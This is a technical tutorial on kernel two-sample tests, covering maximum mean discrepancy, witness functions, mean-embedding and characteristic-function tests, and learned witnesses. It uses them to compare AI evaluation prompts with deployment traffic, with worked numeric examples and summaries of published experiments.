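# Comparing evaluation inputs with deployment inputs by kernel two-sample tests: locating the differences, and whether the i.i.d. assumption holds

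## Two-sample tests, kernels and the witness function

Developers score an AI system on an evaluation set, a fixed collection of inputs, and want to know whether a good score will hold for deployment traffic, the inputs real users send after release. They could find out by grading the traffic, but user prompts come without correct answers, and grading them by hand is slow. The prompts alone are easier to get, so a natural check is to compare the evaluation prompts with a sample of recent traffic to see whether they look alike.

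A larger evaluation set still needs this check, because a large sample of the wrong inputs gives a precise answer only about those inputs. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), a paper on tests in which evaluators deliberately attack a system, points out that an adequately sized study still fails if its prompts do not represent deployment.

A two-sample test is a procedure for deciding whether two samples, here the evaluation inputs and the deployment inputs, came from the same distribution, meaning the same possible inputs with the same probabilities. In *Context-Aware Drift Detection*, Cobb and Van Looveren (2022) describe such tests as the foundation of drift detection, the monitoring of machine-learning systems for changes in their incoming data. The tests covered here use kernels, which are functions that score how similar two inputs are. The standard reference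 for these tests is *A Kernel Two-Sample Test* by Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012).

### From similar inputs to a similar score

Write P for the distribution behind the evaluation set and Q for the distribution behind the deployment traffic. Suppose an evaluator runs a two-sample test, finds no difference, and concludes that the score will hold for users. The reasoning has five premises:

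1. The evaluation items are a sample from some distribution P.
2. The deployment items are an i.i.d. sample from one distribution Q.
3. The representation of the inputs captures what matters about them.
4. A test that finds no difference shows P and Q to be close.
5. Close inputs imply a similar score.

The abbreviation i.i.d. stands for "independent and identically distributed", which means that each item comes from the same distribution and no item affects any other. Repeated rolls of one die are i.i.d. Each premise serves a different purpose, and the sections below examine them in turn.

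Premises 1 and 2 are the mathematical assumptions of the test. If five researchers wrote the evaluation prompts themselves, they did not draw them from a larger pool, and the analyst has to imagine P as the distribution of prompts such people would produce if they kept writing. Cobb and Van Looveren call departures from i.i.d. sampling in deployment "the norm rather than the exception", since different groups use a service at different times and a news story can prompt many similar queries at once.

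Premise 3 is needed because the test works on numbers computed from each prompt, so it treats two prompts with the same numbers as identical even if a reader would see a difference. Premise 4 treats a failure to find a difference as a finding that there is none, which is a common mistake in statistics. Premise 5 concerns the system more than the inputs. A model whose answers change with small changes in wording can score quite differently on two sets of inputs that look nearly alike.

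### What a test decides, and how it errs

A two-sample test has a null hypothesis, P = Q, and an alternative, P ≠ Q. The analyst uses the two samples to compute a test statistic, a single number that tends to be small when the null hypothesis is true and large when it is false. If the statistic is above a threshold, the analyst rejects the null hypothesis and reports a difference.

A two-sample test can report a difference when there is none (a false alarm, or type I error) or miss a difference that exists (a type II error). The false-alarm rate is how often the test reports a difference when there is none, and its power is how often it detects one that exists. The analyst chooses a level α, often 5%, as a ceiling on the false-alarm rate, and this determines the threshold. The analyst can't choose the power in the same way, because it depends on the sample sizes, the statistic, and how P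 and Q differ, which is unknown.

This asymmetry is the main problem with premise 4, and a cleverer test will not remove it. Gretton and colleagues show that no two-sample test can guarantee its power at a fixed sample size without assumptions about the kind of difference. In their construction, with samples of 1,000, Q picks uniformly from a fixed list of a million prompts drawn from P. If P ranges over an endless variety of text, the two distributions are very different, because Q gives no probability to anything off the list. But about six times in ten, 1,000 draws from Q contain no repeats. They then look just like fresh draws from P, so no statistic can separate the two.

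The kernel tests below are consistent, which means that for any fixed P and Q that differ, the power approaches 100% as the samples grow. But an evaluator has only a finite sample, so "no difference found" is evidence only against differences that the test had a fair chance of detecting at that sample size.

### Text embeddings and kernels

Prompts are strings of characters, and there is no obvious way to average them. Leman, Bozkurt and colleagues (2026) observe in *Doubly Robust Deep Kernel Tests for Structured Outcomes* that comparing text sequences requires first choosing a numerical representation or a notion of similarity. The usual choice is a text embedding, a list of numbers, or vector, that a neural network called an encoder produces from the prompt. Prompts with similar meanings tend to get nearby vectors. *DataPrep-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of how well language models prepare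 training data, takes this common approach, using a fixed encoder to turn every text into a vector and running all comparisons on the vectors. The encoder has to stay fixed within a comparison because a different one would change every vector.

A kernel k(x, v) takes two such vectors and returns their similarity. The most common one is the Gaussian kernel,

k(x, v) = exp(−‖x − v‖² / 2σ²),

where ‖x − v‖ is the straight-line distance between the two embeddings. It equals 1 when x and v coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth σ fixes how fast it falls, and so fixes what counts as "near".

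A similarity score k is a kernel only if each input x has a position φ(x) in some space, possibly with infinitely many dimensions, such that k(x, v) is the inner product of φ(x) and φ(v). The analyst never has to write φ(x) down. Its existence alone guarantees that averages and distances computed from kernel values behave like ordinary averages and distances.

### Mean embeddings, the witness and a three-type example

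A text embedding represents one prompt. A mean embedding represents a whole distribution. For a distribution P it is the function

μ_P(v) = E k(X, v),

where X is a random draw from P and E denotes the average over such draws. In words, μ_P(v) is the average similarity of the point v to inputs from P. Doing the same for Q, with Y as the random draw, and subtracting gives the witness function:

w(v) = E k(X, v) − E k(Y, v).

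It is positive at points that resemble evaluation prompts more than traffic, and negative where traffic predominates.

In a small example, every prompt is about coding, an essay or a medical matter, in the proportions 60/30/10 in the evaluation set and 30/50/20 in the traffic. The kernel gives two prompts a similarity of 1 if they are of the same type and 0.2 if they are not. A coding prompt then has an average similarity of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.68 to the evaluation set and 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44 to the traffic. The witness function at a coding prompt is the difference between these averages, 0.24.

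| Prompt type | Share of P | Share of Q | Average similarity to P | Average similarity to Q | Witness w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 60% | 30% | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.24 |
| Essay | 30% | 50% | 0.44 | 0.60 | −0.16 |
| Medical | 10% | 20% | 0.28 | 0.36 | −0.08 |

The witness describes the difference point by point. For a test, one number has to summarise it, and that number is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), the distance between the two mean embeddings. Its square has a convenient formula:

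MMD²(P, Q) = E k(X, X′) − 2 E k(X, Y) + E k(Y, Y′),

where X′ is a second independent draw from P and Y′ a second independent draw from Q. The formula adds the typical similarity within P to the typical similarity within Q and subtracts twice the typical similarity between them. If P = Q, all three averages agree and the total is zero. In the example it is 0.568 − 2 × 0.48 + 0.504 = 0.112. Averaging the witness over P and subtracting its average over Q gives the same number: 0.088 − (−0.024) = 0.112.

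The word "maximum" comes from an equivalent definition. Among all functions on the inputs that are smooth enough, as measured by the kernel, the MMD is the largest gap between a function's average under P and its average under Q. The function that achieves this gap is the witness, up to a constant factor. Gretton and colleagues illustrate this with a normal distribution and a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails. Both have mean 0 and variance 1, so comparing means or variances would not distinguish them. The witness is negative at the centre and in the tails, where the Laplace density is higher, and positive in between.

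A kernel is characteristic if MMD = 0 only when P = Q. The Gaussian kernel is characteristic, but a polynomial kernel of degree two is not, because its MMD depends only on means and variances and would be zero in the bell-curve case.

### Reading the number 0.112

The witness depends on absolute gaps in share, not ratios. It is smallest for medical prompts, even though they are twice as common in the traffic as in the evaluation set, a larger proportional rise than for essays. Gretton and colleagues show that with a stricter kernel, which scores 1 for the same type and 0 for anything else, MMD² becomes the sum of the squared gaps in share, here 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.14. *AgentProv* (2026) uses this version to check whether two providers of a language model pick software tools with the same frequencies. Pearson's older chi-squared statistic divides each squared gap by the expected share and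 so gives rare types more weight. Gretton and colleagues acknowledge that this weighting is optimal for checking a sample against a known finite distribution. Plain MMD gives rare types less weight than chi-squared does, which matters to an evaluator who worries mostly about rare, high-stakes prompts.

MMD² also depends on the kernel. If the similarity across types rises from 0.2 to 0.9, MMD² for the same two mixes falls from 0.112 to 0.014. *Bellman Contraction under MMD* (2026) notes that multiplying a kernel by a constant multiplies MMD² by that constant, so values from different kernels are not comparable. A statement such as "the MMD between our benchmark and our traffic is only 0.01" cannot be interpreted without knowing the kernel and the value that chance alone would give.

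The choice of bandwidth, σ, goes wrong most often. Schrab (2025) works through the extremes in *A Practical Introduction to Kernel Discrepancies*. Any two distinct prompts have a similarity of practically 0 when σ is close to zero, and practically 1 when σ is very large. In both limits the MMD shrinks to zero however different P and Q are, even with a characteristic kernel. A common default sets σ to the median distance between points in the data. This is reasonable when the difference between P and Q is broad, but less so when it is confined to a small cluster of prompts much closer together than the median distance.

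Premise 3 has a related problem that changing the bandwidth cannot fix. If the evaluation mix is still 60/30/10 but traffic is 60/10/30, the shares of essays and medical prompts are swapped. If the encoder also gives essays and medical prompts the same vector, both samples consist of 60% coding prompts and 40% prompts at that shared vector, so the MMD is exactly zero. A characteristic kernel's guarantee covers only the embeddings, and *DataPrep-Bench* accordingly states that the MMD is zero if and only if the two feature distributions are identical. Leman and colleagues, who train a neural network to find the features that best separate two groups of outcomes, guard against this problem by mixing the learned kernel with a characteristic kernel on the original data, whose weight they always keep above zero. Such a second kernel is harder to choose well for raw text, and most comparisons of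 prompts rely on the encoder alone.

### Where the threshold comes from

In practice P and Q are unknown, and the analyst replaces each average in the formula with an average over the samples. The estimate then carries noise, and in its simplest form it is above zero even when P = Q. For the three-type example the amount is easy to work out. If two samples of five prompts each both came from the evaluation mix, the estimated MMD² would average 0.17, which is more than the true difference of 0.112 between evaluation set and traffic. With 100 prompts in each sample the chance average is below 0.01. (An unbiased version leaves out each prompt's similarity to itself. It averages zero under the null hypothesis and can come out negative.)

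So the threshold has to reflect the values of MMD² that can arise by chance at the given sample size. One option is to use a bound that holds for every possible P. Gretton and colleagues derive such bounds and call them conservative. In the example, with 100 prompts per sample and a 5% level, one of these bounds gives a threshold of about 0.24 for MMD², and a test that used it would usually miss the true difference of 0.112.

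The permutation test does much better. Chatalic, Letizia and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Nyström-Based Kernel Two-Sample Test with Permutations*, set it out in steps:

1. Compute the statistic on the real data.
2. Pool the two samples and shuffle the labels "evaluation" and "deployment" at random, keeping the group sizes.
3. Compute the statistic again on the shuffled groups.
4. Repeat the shuffle many times, and reject the null hypothesis if the real value lies among the largest.

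They use 199 shuffles, so there are 200 values including the real one. At a level of 5%, the test rejects if the real value is among the ten largest. The p-value is the share of the 200 values that are at least as large as the real one. For the example with 100 prompts per sample, shuffling would put the threshold near 0.03, far below 0.112.

Suppose three evaluation prompts are all about coding and three deployment prompts are all essays. There are 20 ways to split the six prompts into two labelled groups of three. Two of these, the real split and its mirror image, separate the types completely, so the p-value is 2/20, or 10%. Even total separation cannot reach the 5% level with samples this small. With four prompts on each side, there are 70 splits and the p-value drops to about 3%.

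The procedure works because, if P = Q and the sampling is i.i.d., the labels carry no information and every shuffle was as likely as the real arrangement. Chatalic and colleagues note that the false-alarm guarantee needs only exchangeability, which means that reordering the pooled data leaves its joint probabilities unchanged. I.i.d. data are exchangeable, but traffic in which one person sends many related prompts generally is not, and then the shuffled values are a poor estimate of the values chance would produce.

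For text, there is a particular reason to set the threshold by shuffling labels rather than by a formula. *ASK-NN* (2026) tests a different statistic, based on nearest neighbours, on embeddings of human-written and machine-written texts. On real embeddings, the threshold from its large-sample formula could give a false-alarm rate different from the intended one, so the paper adds a variant that shuffles labels.

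*K-BrowseComp* (2026), a benchmark of Korean questions for web-browsing agents, illustrates the full procedure on a realistic scale. Its makers tested whether their 100 synthetic questions followed the same distribution as their 300 verified ones. An encoder turned each question into 384 numbers, a further step compressed these to fewer dimensions, and a permutation test on the MMD compared the groups. They also trained a classifier to guess which group a question came from. It ranked a random question from one group above a random question from the other about 89% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. This percentage is a useful complement to the MMD value, which is hard to interpret by itself.

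### The cost of comparing every pair

Computing MMD² requires the similarity between every pair of prompts. With 10,000 evaluation prompts and 10,000 from traffic, that is a table of 20,000 × 20,000, or 400 million entries. Because the table is symmetric, only about half of them have to be computed. Shuffling the labels reuses the same similarities and requires only new sums. But the table grows quadratically, so ten times the data means a hundred times the entries, and a busy service can collect a million prompts in a short time.

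Chatalic and colleagues reduce the computation by picking a limited number of landmark points from the pooled data and describing every other point only by its similarity to the landmarks. If the number of landmarks is the square root of the sample size, a setting they try, the 20,000 prompts above would need about 2.8 million similarities. On datasets small enough to run the exact test too, they saw no visible loss of power from the approximation. Chwialkowski, Ramdas and colleagues (2015), in *Fast Two-Sample Testing with Analytic Representations of Probability Measures*, compare the two mean embeddings at only a few randomly chosen points, so the amount of computation is proportional to the sample size.

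### The witness as a tool for criticism

A rejection shows that P and Q differ but not where, so on its own it is of little help to someone repairing an evaluation set. The witness function has a value at every point, so it can be used to locate the differences. Lloyd and Ghahramani (2015), in *Statistical Model Criticism using Kernel Two Sample Tests*, were early to use it this way. They compared real data with data generated by a fitted statistical model and used the witness function to find where the model fit poorly.

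Their simplest case uses 66 measurements that Simon Newcomb made to determine the speed of light. They fitted a bell curve to the measurements, drew 1,000 points from it and tested those points against the data, which gave a p-value below 0.001. The witness function showed that the fitted curve had too little mass at the centre and too much on either side, because two extreme outliers had widened it.

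In a harder case, Lloyd and Ghahramani trained a restricted Boltzmann machine, an early type of generative neural network, on handwritten digits and drew 3,000 images from it. The images looked like digits, but the test rejected the null hypothesis for every digit class. The images nearest the peaks of the witness function showed that the network sometimes generated a different digit from the one requested. Lloyd and Ghahramani then trained 1,500 such networks and took one image from each, to rule out a single unlucky training run. The mistakes persisted, with a 0 in place of a 7 or a 5 in place of an 8. A deeper network no longer confused the digits, but some of its images were "ghosted", with strokes that faded in and out. An analyst can apply the same approach to prompts by computing w for every prompt in both samples and reading the ones with the highest and lowest values.

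In the same paper, Lloyd and Ghahramani acknowledge that the witness function with a Gaussian kernel picks up dense discrepancies but misses isolated ones. When they refitted the bell curve to Newcomb's data without the two outliers, the p-value rose to about 0.5, although the new curve explained those two points very poorly. They defend this as a trade-off, since a test sensitive to every kind of discrepancy would have little power against any of them. This is fair statistically, but it is a problem for safety evaluations because the most concerning prompts may be very rare. Suppose that traffic matches the evaluation mix in the three-type example, except that one prompt in a thousand is of a new, dangerous type instead of a coding prompt. MMD² is then 0.0000016. The average MMD² produced by chance falls to that size only with roughly half a million prompts in each sample, and the full table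 of similarities would then have over a trillion entries.

A witness function over one or two dimensions makes a readable graph, but nobody can plot one over 384. High dimensions also make the witness harder to estimate. The estimate is a difference of two density estimates, and Lloyd and Ghahramani concede that these become too noisy in high dimensions for that interpretation to hold. They therefore projected the data onto the two directions of greatest variation before testing. This worked on an artificial ten-dimensional dataset, where the witness picked out the one badly fitted cluster. But the projection loses any difference that does not appear in those two directions, and the directions in which prompts vary most (language, length, topic) need not be the ones in which evaluation and deployment prompts differ. In NeurIPS's published reviews of *Statistical Model Criticism using Kernel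 Two Sample Tests*, one referee wrote that the crucial issue was the choice of kernel and its parameters, which the method leaves to the user. Lloyd and Ghahramani agreed that the choice needed more discussion.

Even where one can find the peaks of the witness, they may be the wrong places to look, because the height of a peak is not adjusted for sampling noise. Suppose, again with the three-type kernel, that coding prompts fall from 50% of the evaluation set to 40% of traffic, medical prompts rise from none to 6%, and essays make up the rest. The witness is 0.08 at coding and −0.048 at medical, so coding is the higher peak. With 100 prompts in each sample, the standard error of the estimate is 0.056 at coding and 0.019 at medical. The coding gap is therefore 1.4 standard errors from zero, which could easily arise by chance. The medical gap is 2.5 standard errors from zero, so it is better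 evidence that P and Q differ, even though its peak is lower.

In *Interpretable Distribution Features with Maximum Testing Power*, Jitkrittum, Szabó and colleagues (2016) criticise the raw witness because a test's power depends on the variance of the witness as well as its size. They still compare mean embeddings at a few points, but learn from the data the points where the difference stands out most clearly from the noise. *A Witness Two-Sample Test* (2021) reaches a compatible result, showing that the witness with the best power weights the difference in mean embeddings by its precision, the inverse of its variance.

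## Choosing test locations that best separate two samples

An analyst can evaluate the witness function at a few points, called test locations, instead of searching the whole function for peaks. Chwialkowski and colleagues proved that if P and Q differ, their mean embeddings differ at a single randomly drawn location with probability 1, so even random locations are enough in principle.

The reason is the smoothness of the kernel. The Gaussian kernel is analytic, which means that its values in any small region determine its values everywhere else, and the witness function built from it is analytic too. Such a function cannot be zero throughout a region unless it is zero everywhere. So when P ≠ Q, the points at which the witness is exactly zero take up no volume, and a random draw will miss them. (The kernel must also be characteristic, and the analyst must draw the location from a continuous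 distribution.)

A nonzero difference can still be far too small to detect. Suppose every prompt has an embedding of length 1 in 384 dimensions, σ = 1, and the analyst draws a location from a standard normal distribution. The location will lie nearly 20 units from every prompt, and its similarity to each will be about 10⁻⁸⁴, so the witness is effectively flat there.

Chwialkowski and colleagues tuned the kernel width on held-out data but chose the locations at random, because they thought tuning both would give their tests an unfair advantage over rival methods. Jitkrittum and colleagues tuned the locations as well.

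### The ME test, step by step

The mean-embedding test, or ME test, compares the two samples at J locations v₁, …, v_J. In the optimised version the analyst proceeds as follows:

1. Split each sample at random into a training half and a test half.
2. Pair each evaluation prompt xᵢ with a deployment prompt yᵢ, and record the difference in their similarity to each location: zᵢ = (k(xᵢ, v₁) − k(yᵢ, v₁), …, k(xᵢ, v_J) − k(yᵢ, v_J)).
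3. Compute the average z̄ of these vectors and their covariance matrix S, and combine them into λ = n z̄ᵀ(S + γI)⁻¹z̄, where n is the number of pairs, I is the identity matrix and γ is a small positive number.
4. On the training half, adjust the locations and the kernel width σ to make λ as large as possible.
5. Fix the locations and the width, compute λ on the test half, and report a difference if it exceeds the threshold.

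The pairing in step 2 is arbitrary and only simplifies the arithmetic. Each entry of z̄ estimates the witness at one location. With a single location and negligible γ, λ is the squared ratio of the estimated witness to its standard error, so an estimate 2.5 standard errors from zero gives λ = 6.25.

With several locations, multiplying by the inverse of S also prevents double counting. Two locations close together give nearly the same information, so adding the second hardly raises λ. Jitkrittum and colleagues illustrate this with samples from two normal distributions with different means. The samples overlap least in two regions, one on each side. When the first location is in one region, λ is highest with the second in the other.

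The threshold comes from the chi-squared distribution with J degrees of freedom, χ²(J), which is the distribution of the sum of the squares of J independent standard normal variables. At the 5% level it is 3.84 for one location, 5.99 for two and 11.07 for five. Chwialkowski and colleagues chose this form of statistic because the threshold for a plain sum of squared differences would depend on the data, and finding it would require many rounds of shuffling.

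Step 4 uses gradient ascent, which repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that raises λ fastest. It adjusts 1,921 numbers, which are the 384 coordinates of each of the five locations and one kernel width. Jitkrittum and colleagues draw the starting locations at random from normal distributions fitted to the two samples, so that they lie near real data. Different starting locations can lead to different peaks of λ, which they regard as a sign that there are several good ways to tell the samples apart.

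### Why noise matters

The stricter kernel again gives a similarity of 1 within a type and 0 across types. Type A makes up 50% of the evaluation set and 45% of the traffic. Type B is absent from the evaluation set and makes up 3% of the traffic. At a location of either type, the true witness μ is the gap between that type's shares of the evaluation set and the traffic, p and q. The variance σ² of a single difference zᵢ is p(1 − p) + q(1 − q) (this σ² is unrelated to the kernel width).

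| Location | Share of P | Share of Q | Gap μ | Variance σ² | μ²/σ² | λ with 200 test items per sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 50% | 45% | 0.05 | 0.498 | 0.005 | 1.0 |
| Type B | 0% | 3% | −0.03 | 0.029 | 0.031 | 6.2 |

The raw witness is larger at A, but the test statistic is expected to exceed the threshold of 3.84 only at B. Chance variation at A is large relative to the gap, so the test would detect the difference there about 17% of the time. At B, the test rejects when at least four of the 200 traffic prompts are type B and none in the evaluation set are, which happens about 85% of the time.

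Using both locations makes the test worse. The expected λ rises only from 6.2 to 6.7, because A adds little, while the threshold rises from 3.84 to 5.99, so power falls from about 85% to about 70%. An evaluator may add locations to see more of the difference, but each one raises the threshold, so a new location is worthwhile only if it captures a substantial difference.

### What splitting the data protects

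Suppose P = Q and an analyst tries 20 unrelated locations on the same data, then compares the largest λ with 3.84. Each location has a 5% chance of exceeding this threshold, so the largest λ exceeds it about 64% of the time. Gradient ascent searches over far more than 20 locations, so its false positive rate would be even higher.

Splitting the data removes this problem. If P = Q, the locations that look best on the training half do so by chance. Those chance patterns don't carry over to the test half, so λ computed there follows χ²(J) in large samples, as it would at any fixed set of locations. The threshold depends only on J, so the search does not affect it. This argument requires the two halves to be independent, which a random split guarantees when the items are i.i.d.

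Choosing the test location from the data leaves only half the data for the test itself. In the example, the analyst has to collect 400 items per sample to test on 200. If the analyst had known in advance to look at B, all 400 could have gone into the test, and the expected λ would have been 12.4 instead of 6.2.

The χ² threshold is also a large-sample approximation. When the test half is small, the analyst can instead set the threshold with a permutation test, keeping the locations fixed and shuffling the sample labels within that half.

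### The power bound and the role of γ

Jitkrittum and colleagues justify maximising λ with a lower bound on the test's power. The statistic λ estimates λₙ = n μᵀΣ⁻¹μ, where μ and Σ are the true mean and covariance of zᵢ. For large n, the power is at least L(λₙ), which is 1 minus three terms that shrink exponentially. L increases with λₙ, so locations with a higher λₙ have a higher guaranteed power.

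The test's actual power may be much higher than this lower bound. The bound gives a reason to maximise λ, but simulation is a better way to estimate how many prompts to collect.

A second theorem covers the estimate of λₙ that the analyst maximises on the training half. As that half grows, the estimate (divided by n) converges to the true value at all permitted locations and widths at once, so the locations that maximise it end up close to the best ones. Jitkrittum and colleagues ensure this by keeping the locations a minimum distance apart and within a bounded region. An evaluator fitting 1,921 numbers with 150 training prompts is far from the large-sample limit. The false-alarm rate is still correct, but the learned locations may be poor and the power low.

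Adding the constant γ to the diagonal of S keeps the calculation stable. Without it, if two locations nearly coincide, S is close to singular, and small errors in S produce large errors in λ. The χ² threshold remains correct in large samples as long as γ shrinks to zero as n grows. A positive γ can only reduce λ, so it lowers the test's power but does not cause extra false alarms.

A large γ also undoes the adjustment for noise. With γ = 0.3 in the example, the variances at A and B become about 0.80 and 0.33, and the expected λ falls to 0.63 at A and 0.55 at B. The noisier location, A, then scores higher, as it would on the raw witness. Jitkrittum and colleagues therefore set γ as small as they can while still inverting the matrix reliably.

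### The cost of the test

The final test takes on the order of J³ + J²n + dJn operations, where d is the number of dimensions. The three terms are for inverting the J × J matrix, computing the covariances, and computing the similarities, respectively. Each step of gradient ascent takes on the order of J³ + dJ²n operations. Both grow linearly with n. With five locations and 10,000 test prompts from each source, the test computes 100,000 similarities, while the full MMD computes roughly 200 million.

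The optimised ME test loses its speed advantage over the quadratic-time MMD test at small sample sizes. Jitkrittum and colleagues report that it took 142.5 seconds to compare two groups of 394 research papers, while the MMD test took 32.7. Most of the ME test's time seems to be spent fitting the normal distributions that supply the starting points, since the version with random locations took 130 seconds. They suggest starting from randomly chosen data points instead. With 10,000 test items per sample and 1,500 dimensions, the whole ME procedure took less than ten minutes, whereas the quadratic-time MMD test was too slow to run.

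### Frequencies instead of locations

Test locations work well when the difference is concentrated in a few places. Chwialkowski and colleagues devised the smooth characteristic function (SCF) test for differences that repeat at a fine scale across the whole space. The characteristic function of P, φ_P(w) = E exp(i wᵀX), describes how P varies at each frequency w. The SCF test compares the two distributions at J frequencies. Each frequency contributes a sine and a cosine, so the threshold comes from χ²(2J). Jitkrittum and colleagues learn the frequencies in the same way as the locations.

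The smoothing is essential because two different distributions can have characteristic functions that agree over a whole interval of frequencies, and a test that uses only frequencies in that interval cannot separate them. Averaging each characteristic function over neighbouring frequencies spreads any difference out, so a few frequencies are enough to detect it.

The SCF test does best on a standard artificial problem called Blobs, in which each distribution is a four-by-four grid of clusters. The clusters of P and Q have the same centres but different shapes, so the difference is small in scale and repeats across the grid. An ME test would need many locations to capture it. With learned frequencies, the SCF test had more power than the quadratic MMD at most sample sizes. Chwialkowski and colleagues had found that the quadratic MMD had more power than their test with random frequencies,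 although their test had more power for the same computing time.

Chwialkowski and colleagues also ran their tests on real data from particle physics, comparing the angles of four particle jets in collisions that did and did not produce a Higgs boson. These angles carry very little information about the boson. The SCF test detected the difference more often than the quadratic MMD, which the researchers could run on at most 5,100 items.

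For prompts, the ME test is usually the better choice. Its locations are points in the space of prompts, so the evaluator can look up the prompts near them. The SCF test uses frequencies, which describe variation across the whole space and don't identify particular prompts. Its guarantee also assumes that each distribution has a bounded density, which fails when many users send exactly the same short message, because a single point then has positive probability. The guarantee for the ME test covers such distributions too.

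### How much power learning the locations adds

Jitkrittum and colleagues ran each experiment 500 times at a significance level of 1%. On artificial data with P = Q, the false-alarm rate stayed close to that level. When P and Q were normal distributions that differed only in the variance of one coordinate, the ME test with learned locations beat the quadratic MMD at every sample size. When they differed only in the mean of one coordinate, the ME test with five learned locations and 10,000 test items kept 100% power as the number of dimensions grew, whereas its power with random locations fell steadily.

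Their experiment on text is closer to comparing prompts. They used keywords in the titles of 5,903 papers from the machine-learning conference NIPS to pick out those on Bayesian inference, deep learning, learning theory and neuroscience. They represented each paper by the weighted frequencies of 2,000 randomly selected nouns, and used a single test location. The table gives the share of the 500 runs in which each test reported a difference. In the last row both samples are Bayesian papers, so every reported difference is a false alarm.

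| Papers compared | Test papers per group | ME, learned location | ME, random location | SCF, learned frequency | Quadratic MMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes – Neuroscience | 394 | 1.00 | 0.300 | 0.828 | 0.952 |
| Bayes – Deep learning | 216 | 0.954 | 0.034 | 0.688 | 0.906 |
| Bayes – Learning theory | 138 | 0.990 | 0.774 | 0.836 | 1.00 |
| Learning theory – Deep learning | 149 | 0.956 | 0.052 | 0.656 | 0.876 |
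| Learning theory – Neuroscience | 146 | 0.960 | 0.572 | 0.590 | 1.00 |
| Bayes – Bayes | 215 | 0.012 | 0.018 | 0.012 | 0.022 |

Learning the test location raised the detection rate for the contrast between Bayesian and deep-learning papers to 95% of runs, from 3% with a random location, which was barely above the false-alarm rate. The comparison with the quadratic MMD was closer, with the ME test ahead in three comparisons and behind in two. The MMD was also at a disadvantage because it used half the papers to choose its kernel width. With a width fixed in advance, it could have tested on all of them.

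These papers were also easy to tell apart because the researchers chose the groups by topic, and papers on neuroscience and Bayesian inference use different nouns. An evaluation set and the deployment inputs may cover the same topics but differ in phrasing, length or difficulty, and a result on word frequencies is weak evidence about how well the method would work there.

The last experiment used photographs of 70 amateur actors, reduced to 48 × 34 pixels. One group contained happy, neutral and surprised faces, and the other contained afraid, angry and disgusted ones. With 201 test images per group and one location, the ME test had a power of 0.998 with a learned location and 0.656 with a random one, while the learned SCF test and the quadratic MMD both reached 1.00. The images were not strictly independent because every actor posed for all the expressions, so the same faces appeared in both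 groups and could appear in both halves of the split.

### Learning a whole witness function

Any weighted sum of the J similarities has a ratio of its squared average difference to the variance of that average. For any fixed set of locations, λ is (apart from γ) the largest value this ratio can reach over all choices of weights. The ME test is therefore equivalent to building a witness function from J bumps, one at each location. The analyst uses the training half to choose the bumps' positions and widths, but recomputes their weights from scratch on the test half. *A Witness Two-Sample Test* criticises this as a waste of training data.

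With one location, λ discards only the sign of the difference. If the training half shows that type B is more common in traffic, the analyst could test for a difference in that direction alone, and λ would need to exceed 2.71 instead of 3.84. With more locations, λ discards more information.

In a witness two-sample test, the analyst fits an entire function h on the training half, then checks on the test half whether the average of h differs between the two samples. The best h maximises the signal-to-noise ratio, the difference between its two averages divided by a measure of its spread. Reshuffling the labels takes very little compute because h is computed only once for each prompt, however many reshuffles the analyst runs. On Blobs and the Higgs data, such tests had higher power than the 2016 ME and SCF tests.

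Kübler, Stimper and colleagues (2022) made this approach much easier to apply in *AutoML Two-Sample Test* by proving that ordinary regression finds the most powerful witness. The analyst labels evaluation prompts 1 and deployment prompts 0, then trains a model to predict the label with the smallest squared error. With equal sample sizes, the ideal model returns p(x)/(p(x) + q(x)), the probability that a prompt x came from the evaluation set. For the two types above, this is 0.53 at A and 0 at B, so almost all the contrast is at B, as it should be. Any standard prediction software can do the fitting, including packages that choose the model automatically.

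The method was tested on 33 artificial changes to each of two image collections. It detected 46% of the changes with 100 images per sample before splitting, 67% with 1,000 and 87% with 10,000. A test that combines many MMD kernels and needs no split detected 43%, 58% and 79% at the same sample sizes. Rounding the model's output to a yes-or-no guess lowered the power (from 61% to 51% with 500 images) because confident and marginal predictions then counted equally.

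One of their comparisons is relevant to choosing a text encoder. They ran the same test on raw pixels and on the output of a network already trained to classify the images. When the change was the removal of images of one class, the test's power at 100 images was 77% on the network's output and 50% on raw pixels. When the change was a small amount of random noise, its power at 10,000 images was 3% on the network's output and 80% on raw pixels. The classifier had learned to ignore noise, and an encoder trained to capture a prompt's meaning could similarly hide differences in spelling or formatting.

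Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Flow Two-Sample Tests*, learn a more elaborate witness using a method from image generators. They draw an item x from P and an item y from Q, pick a point on the line between them, and train a neural network to predict the displacement from x to y given that point. If P = Q, then x and y are interchangeable. Because the points are also picked symmetrically about the middle of the line, opposite displacements are equally likely at every point, so the average displacement there is zero. On the test half, they check whether the predicted displacements agree with the real ones.

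CIFAR-10.1 is a collection of new images gathered to imitate CIFAR-10 for the same classification task, so comparing the two resembles comparing an evaluation set with an attempt to reproduce it. At the 5% level, one version of the zero-flow test detected the difference 99.8% of the time, compared with 94.0% for the best MMD test without data splitting and 78.4% for the test by Kübler and colleagues. But when Wang and colleagues compared 1,000 real images with 1,000 from a recent one-step generator, the same MMD test detected the difference in 79% of runs, and the better version of their zero-flow test did so in 60%. They did not include the 2016 ME test.

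Using the whole witness function usually gives more power than using a few locations, but the result is harder to summarise because the user has to read the prompts with the highest and lowest scores and work out what they have in common. The ME test returns only J points, which is an advantage if those points are informative.

There is no settled way to divide the data between training and testing. *A Witness Two-Sample Test* found that with one well-chosen kernel, fixed in advance, tests that used all the data for testing outperformed tests that split it. When the procedure also had to choose among ten kernels, using more than half the data for training worked better. Since the best proportion is unknown in advance, the paper recommends equal halves. Kübler and colleagues give the same advice but acknowledge that equal halves are not generally optimal. They also considered swapping the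 halves, so that every item is used once for training and once for testing, but the two results would then depend on each other and the usual p-values would not apply.

### When one of the samples is small

Splitting does the most harm when one sample contains only a few items. Splitting 20 items evenly leaves 10 for learning and 10 for testing, which is too few for either. Collecting more of the other sample does not help. *LOTTERY* (Tian, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by learning only from the large sample, called the reference, and keeping every item of the small one, called the query, for the test.

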